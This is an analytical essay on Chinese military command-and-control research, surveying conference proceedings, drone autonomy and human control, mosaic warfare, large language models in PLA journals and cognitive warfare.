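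In *Research on Knowledge Extraction of Maritime Operational Decision-Making Sentences*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2022) want to build a knowledge base from naval planning documents. Their abstract describes extracting the specialised terms and then finding those that mean the same thing, so that a ship with two names is not entered in the database twice. It gives no measure of accuracy. Staff officers would gladly hand over this routine office work, which is also where the PLA's complaints about incompatible data begin.

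### What is left to the commander

Yin and Chu are unusually specific about who makes which decisions. While the radio link works, the drone's computer handles urgent flight safety matters, and people on the ground judge the situation, confirm the target and decide whether to release a weapon. If the link fails, a lead drone chosen in advance takes over, plans the attack and distributes it to the others. The drones can then confirm targets and release weapons only under conditional authority they received beforehand.

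This means that an enemy who jams the link also moves the decision to fire from a person to a machine. The paper does not discuss this. It gives two reasons for keeping people involved: computers on the aircraft are much weaker than those on the ground, and a machine's optimised choice does not yet reflect the commander's intentions well. It predicts that more computing power will solve the first problem and concludes that drones must move towards autonomous attack, but faster processors would not help with the second problem.

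Their division of labour is close to the mainstream of Chinese military commentary. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, examined 52 articles published in Chinese official media between October 2017 and December 2020. Most writers expected humans to remain in command, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. Some cited the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Others argued that machines lack the creativity to deceive an enemy or seize an unexpected chance. A minority thought that war would become so fast and complex that machines would eventually replace people completely.

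Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that articles in the *PLA Daily*, which make up more than two thirds of their sample, often pass over technical questions. The conference papers, by contrast, have to be precise about the technology, but most of their titles don't indicate where a commander would fit in. The agents of Mao and Jiang and their colleagues belong to the tactical level, where even mainstream writers expect little human control. Because the units in a trained QMIX team act on their own scores, a person who uses the team shapes its behaviour mostly in advance, by choosing the scenarios and the points.

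China's official position sounds stricter. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, in China's account of the November 2026 Trump–Xi talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Yin and Chu's drones would meet that standard after losing their link only if permission given before take-off counts as control.

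## The 2024 and 2025 papers and the arrival of large models

Between the October 2023 and May 2024 conferences, the official list of topics grew from about a dozen entries to 32. The additions included "GPT technology", "big model theory" and "meta-universes". There is much less evidence that the papers changed too.

### The volumes since 2022

Springer has published English proceedings for every conference from the tenth to the thirteenth in its series Lecture Notes in Electrical Engineering (LNEE). The 2023 volume contains 66 papers. The twelfth conference filled two volumes, which libraries catalogue as *Proceedings of 2024 12th China Conference on Command and Control Volume I* and *Proceedings of 2024 12th China Conference on Command and Control Volume II* (2024). The thirteenth has one volume, *Proceedings of 2025 13th China Conference on Command and Control* (2026), which has 748 pages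 according to an advance listing and 725 according to a later listing for the hardcover.

| Conference | LNEE volume | Pages | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th, July 2022 | 949 | 932 | 82 |
| 11th, October 2023 | 1124 | 740 | 66 |
| 12th, May 2024 | 1266 and 1267 | 491 + 463 = 954 | About 80 (estimate) |
| 13th, May 2025 | One volume | 748 or 725 | About 60 (estimate) |

The estimates are based on typical paper lengths. Papers averaged just over 11 pages in 2022 and 2023. In the 2025 volume, the thirty-third paper begins on page 397, so the first 32 average about 12 pages. If the estimates are right, the English proceedings shrank by about a quarter between 2024 and 2025. Some authors may have preferred the Chinese-language proceedings.

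There is no sign yet of a volume for the fourteenth conference. The 2025 hardcover, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control's *Proceedings of 2025 13th China Conference on Command and Control* (2026), came out on 31 January 2026, eight and a half months after the conference. With the same delay, the next volume would come out at the end of January 2027.

The engineering databases EI Compendex and Scopus index the series, according to the front matter of the 2022 volume. Indexed papers help academic careers, which may be one reason the conference attracts work with little connection to command.

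### The topic lists compared

The lists for 2022 and 2023 are nearly identical. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control's 2025 list repeats the 2024 list word for word, so all its new entries had appeared by 2024. The table pairs the older entries with their closest successors and adds four entries that had no predecessor.

| Subject | 2022 and 2023 | 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent command | System engineering technology for intelligent command and control | Intelligent command and dispatch system and technology |
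| Joint operations | Joint cooperative command and control organization management | Multi-domain command and control |
| Unmanned systems | Unmanned systems | Unmanned systems command and control |
| Swarms | Swarm intelligence and cooperative control | Cluster intelligence and cooperative control |
| Games | Intelligent gaming theory and technology | Cognitive game, intelligent game theory and technology |
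| Simulated copies | CPS parallel management and control | Meta-universes, digital twins and parallel systems |
| Awareness | Cyberspace situational awareness technology | Cyberspace situational awareness and mapping; multi-domain situational awareness and cognition |
| People and machines | Human–machine interaction and virtual reality | Virtual reality, human–computer interaction and intelligent wearable technology |
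| Bases | Intelligent military camp technology | Smart barracks system management |
| Air traffic | Architecture design for intelligent air traffic control | Intelligent air traffic control and integrated transportation |
| 5G | 5G and intelligent command, control and management integration technology | None |
| Agility | Agility in the network age | None |
| Machine learning | None | Artificial intelligence – machine learning, GPT technology |
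| Large models | None | Big data, big model theory and technology |
| Human behaviour | None | Cognitive and behavioural theory techniques |
| Blockchain | None | Blockchain technology |

Many of the differences are in wording. "Cluster" and "swarm" are probably translations of nearly the same Chinese term. In both lists, "games" are strategic contests, as in wargames and game theory. A "parallel" system is a simulated copy that runs beside the real one so that staff can try a plan there first, and "digital twin" is a newer name for a similar idea.

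Only two of the 32 entries refer to GPT or large models. Much of the list's growth came from subjects other than AI, with special operations, supply chains, satellite resources, data links and the electromagnetic spectrum all gaining their own entries. The longer list therefore reflects broader coverage overall, including more on AI.

The date of the change is also a little uncertain, because these lists come from Springer's descriptions of the books. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after that year's conference and eleven months before the next. The organisers could have invited papers on it for 2023 while Springer reused the old description.

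Several subjects appeared in papers before they appeared on the list. In 2022, sixteen titles named a machine-learning method, although the list had no entry for machine learning. The same volume has a paper on blockchain-based data links for groups of unmanned vehicles and two on "twin" systems, both co-written by Shi Huaifeng.

The metaverse had also appeared by the 2023 conference, where Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) presented *Meta-Battlefield*. They proposed a force in which each soldier commands several modular unmanned units on land, at sea and in the air. Sensors across the units supply data for a virtual battlefield, which the soldier sees through augmented-reality equipment. The design also includes virtual combat partners and a system that detects when the soldier is tired. Fatigue detection is sensible because a person directing several machines through a headset may become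 the slowest part of the system. The expected benefits of the design are fewer casualties and better decisions, but the abstract reports no trial of the concept.

### What the known titles show

Libraries and booksellers list too few titles from 2023 and 2024 for a count like the one for 2022. A catalogue record of the 2023 volume from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control lists ten of the 66 titles. Two of the ten name a machine-learning method, the same share as in 2022. One is about training an air combat agent partly by self-play, in which a program improves by fighting versions of itself, and the other applies reinforcement learning to wargames. The other eight cover subjects including missile guidance, the edges of sea ice and the threat that hypersonic weapons pose to information systems.

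A bookseller's page for the second 2024 volume, *Proceedings of 2024 12th China Conference on Command and Control*, lists four papers. One reviews ways to train software on radar images when only a few are labelled, which is useful because labelling them takes experts a long time. Another is about building software from small independent services, and a third is about finding the most important nodes in a radio network.

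The fourth title contains "neural networks" but belongs to control theory. It concerns how to make a network of connected units settle into a desired state even when signals between them arrive late. "Finite-time" control guarantees that the network settles by some deadline, which can depend on where it started, while "fixed-time" control sets the same deadline for every starting point. In a "signed graph", some units pull their neighbours into agreement and others push them away. This mathematics can apply to drone formations, but it has no direct connection with the neural networks behind chatbots.

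None of these titles is about large models, and neither are the two 2025 papers described below. This is only weak evidence that the conference had no papers on the subject. If a tenth of the papers in 2024 and 2025 were about large models, six titles drawn at random would still include none of them more than half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The publisher's five keywords for the 2025 volume add slightly to the evidence, since they include unmanned systems, cyberspace security and intelligent command and control, but not large models.

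### Mosaic warfare on land

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) brought the American idea of mosaic warfare to the 2025 conference in *Preliminary Analysis of the Structure of Land Unmanned Combat Systems*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, promoted this approach, which replaces a few large platforms with many small units that a commander can recombine for each task, like tiles in a mosaic.

A tank carries its own sights, gun, armour and radio, so a single hit can destroy all of them. A mosaic force spreads these functions across cheap vehicles that can replace one another, much as Yin and Chu's 2022 kill net did with aircraft.

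The drawback is that there are more decisions to make. There are 500 ways to form a team with one of each from ten scouts, five relays and ten launchers. The best choice changes whenever a vehicle breaks down or moves out of range, so software has to do much of the choosing. This is why "decision-centric operations" appears alongside AI in the paper's keywords. In American writing on the subject, the aim is to decide faster and better than the enemy and to give the enemy harder decisions.

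Yu and colleagues, at the Beijing Institute of Technology, argue that traditional land forces have suffered heavy losses in the war in Ukraine and have struggled to seize territory, and that unmanned forces built on the mosaic concept will be the next stage. They then design an architecture for such a force, but report no simulation or field test in the abstract.

The losses in Ukraine are a good reason to look for an alternative to tanks, but they don't show that small robots could take ground where tanks fail. A force of separate vehicles depends on radio much more than a tank does, and both armies in Ukraine jam radio intensively. Somebody also has to hold a village after the robots reach it. At least four contributions to the 2025 conference drew on this war, including the three papers in the Chinese-language proceedings, and PLA and civilian authors share the interest.

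The conference still publishes a lot of ordinary engineering. The next paper in the volume, *Visual Intersection Measurement System with Cooperative Differential Positioning and Digital Angle Measurement* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from the Beijing Institute of Technology, describes a system that locates a target by sighting it from two stations and calculating where the lines of sight cross. The stations, which can be more than 600 metres apart, determine their positions relative to each other without an outside reference station, and precise encoders measure the angles.

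The system is intended for test ranges and, unlike the designs for future battlefields, comes with measurements. In experiments, relative position errors stayed below 0.1 metres and angle errors within one milliradian, the angle that one metre spans at a distance of a kilometre. If a target is at distance r from a station and the two lines of sight meet at an angle γ, an error of δ in that station's angle moves the calculated position by about rδ/sin γ. For stations 600 metres apart and a target 600 metres from each, γ is 60 degrees and an error of one milliradian moves the position by 0.7 metres. For a target about 1,730 metres from each, γ falls to 20 degrees and the error grows to 5 metres. Placing the stations farther apart keeps γ large, so it is useful that the system works across 600 metres.

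### Large models in the journals

Chinese military researchers were writing about large models by 2024, but the documented work is in journals. *Aiwu Large Model+*, by Cui, Gao and colleagues, describes a system that the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, developed for commanders. The system combines a language model with a collection of military texts and carefully written prompts, which give the model instructions and background along with a question.

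The specialised texts matter because soldiers use ordinary words in unusual ways. An officer who reports "contact" has met the enemy, and a model trained mostly on web pages might miss this. Cui and colleagues compared models and worked through example cases, and report advantages in understanding military terms and handling multiple kinds of input, such as text and images. They also want to extend the system to passing instructions to crewed and unmanned platforms, where misreading a word would do much more harm than in a summary, but the abstract gives no error rate.

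A more modest use of language models is to organize data. *指控领域数据中台的大语言模型应用设计* proposes using a language model adapted to command and control with other models on a shared data platform. One of its four applications extracts the elements of an event. For example, software could take the sentence "two patrol boats left the harbour at six" and record what moved, from where and when, in a form other programs can search. The researchers demonstrated the method on one task platform. This seems a likelier early use than planning battles, because PLA writers complain of data stuck in separate systems and staff can check each entry against the original report.

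Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, are more worried. In *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限*, they examine how ChatGPT-like tools would change the flow of information through a command system. They expect either very large gains in intelligence work or, because of the tools' limitations, catastrophic consequences. A model might, for instance, add an invented battalion to an otherwise accurate summary, and planners who use the summary without the original reports would then include the battalion in their plan. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2024) list "human in the loop" among the keywords of *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology*. A person who checks the summary could catch such a mistake if there is time to go back to the reports.

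Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, lists the shortage of trustworthy data among the main obstacles to AI in command, along with bias, unreliability, political risk and a lack of talent. She expects simulations to help because they can both train officers and produce data for an eventual "command brain". Models trained on that data would inherit any mistakes in the simulation.

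The language models often come from outside the armed forces. Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download, had become a preferred base for Chinese military and security applications, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*. By May 2025 an exhibitor at the conference was using the Chinese model DeepSeek, so dependence on American models may already have weakened.

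Foreign readers have overinterpreted papers of this kind before. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including one from the technology company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in Hong Kong on the next trading day. The report relied on a paper in *Command Control & Simulation*, a research institute's journal. According to Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024), the paper was vague and badly written, contained no military AI and no experiment on Baidu's model, and established no link with the PLA.

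### Cognitive warfare

Cognitive warfare is action aimed at what an opponent perceives, believes and decides. For example, one side can feed the other's radar operators a convincing false track. The operators would notice jamming, but they believe the false track, and their commander may send the reserves the wrong way. Propaganda aimed at soldiers or voters is also cognitive warfare.

None of the topic lists includes the term itself, but three entries from 2024 come close: "cognitive game", "cognitive and behavioural theory techniques" and "multi-domain situational awareness and cognition". All three could equally cover harmless research, such as how tired operators read a crowded screen.

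This interest also predates the new list. In 2022 Zhou Jian and four co-authors contributed an eleven-page review of American psychological warfare. Judging by its title, the review covers the main forces that conduct it and the state of research. A review of another country's forces is poor evidence of what China plans to do. The 2023 volume includes a paper on the defensive problem of recognising military deception, which it approaches by weighing several criteria together.

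The best short statement of a broad Chinese argument about cognition in war is the abstract of a talk Liu Guozhi gave in 2022 at a different conference, which also covered power grids and cyber insurance. Liu is a physicist at the Academy of Military Sciences and former head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission. He describes future war as a hybrid contest for control, centred on cognition and decision. He predicts that superior intelligence, meaning thinking power, will matter more than firepower or information, and that its highest form will combine people and machines. In his view, the main task will shift from destroying opponents to controlling them while minimising deaths and damage to society.

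Liu makes the enemy's "brain" the central target and lists five ways to attack it: confusing it with complexity, killing leaders, setting traps, applying pressure through public opinion, and exhausting it with speed. The list stretches the idea of cognition far, since killing a leader is an old-fashioned use of force. Confusing the enemy with complexity is closer to the conference papers. A mosaic force that can attack in 500 combinations gives enemy staff far more to analyse than a column of tanks does, but its own commander also has to deal with those 500 combinations.

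Liu also called for basic research into "cognitive games", two years before the phrase appeared in the conference's topic list. The phrase was probably already in use in the field, so the organisers may have taken it from him or from others.
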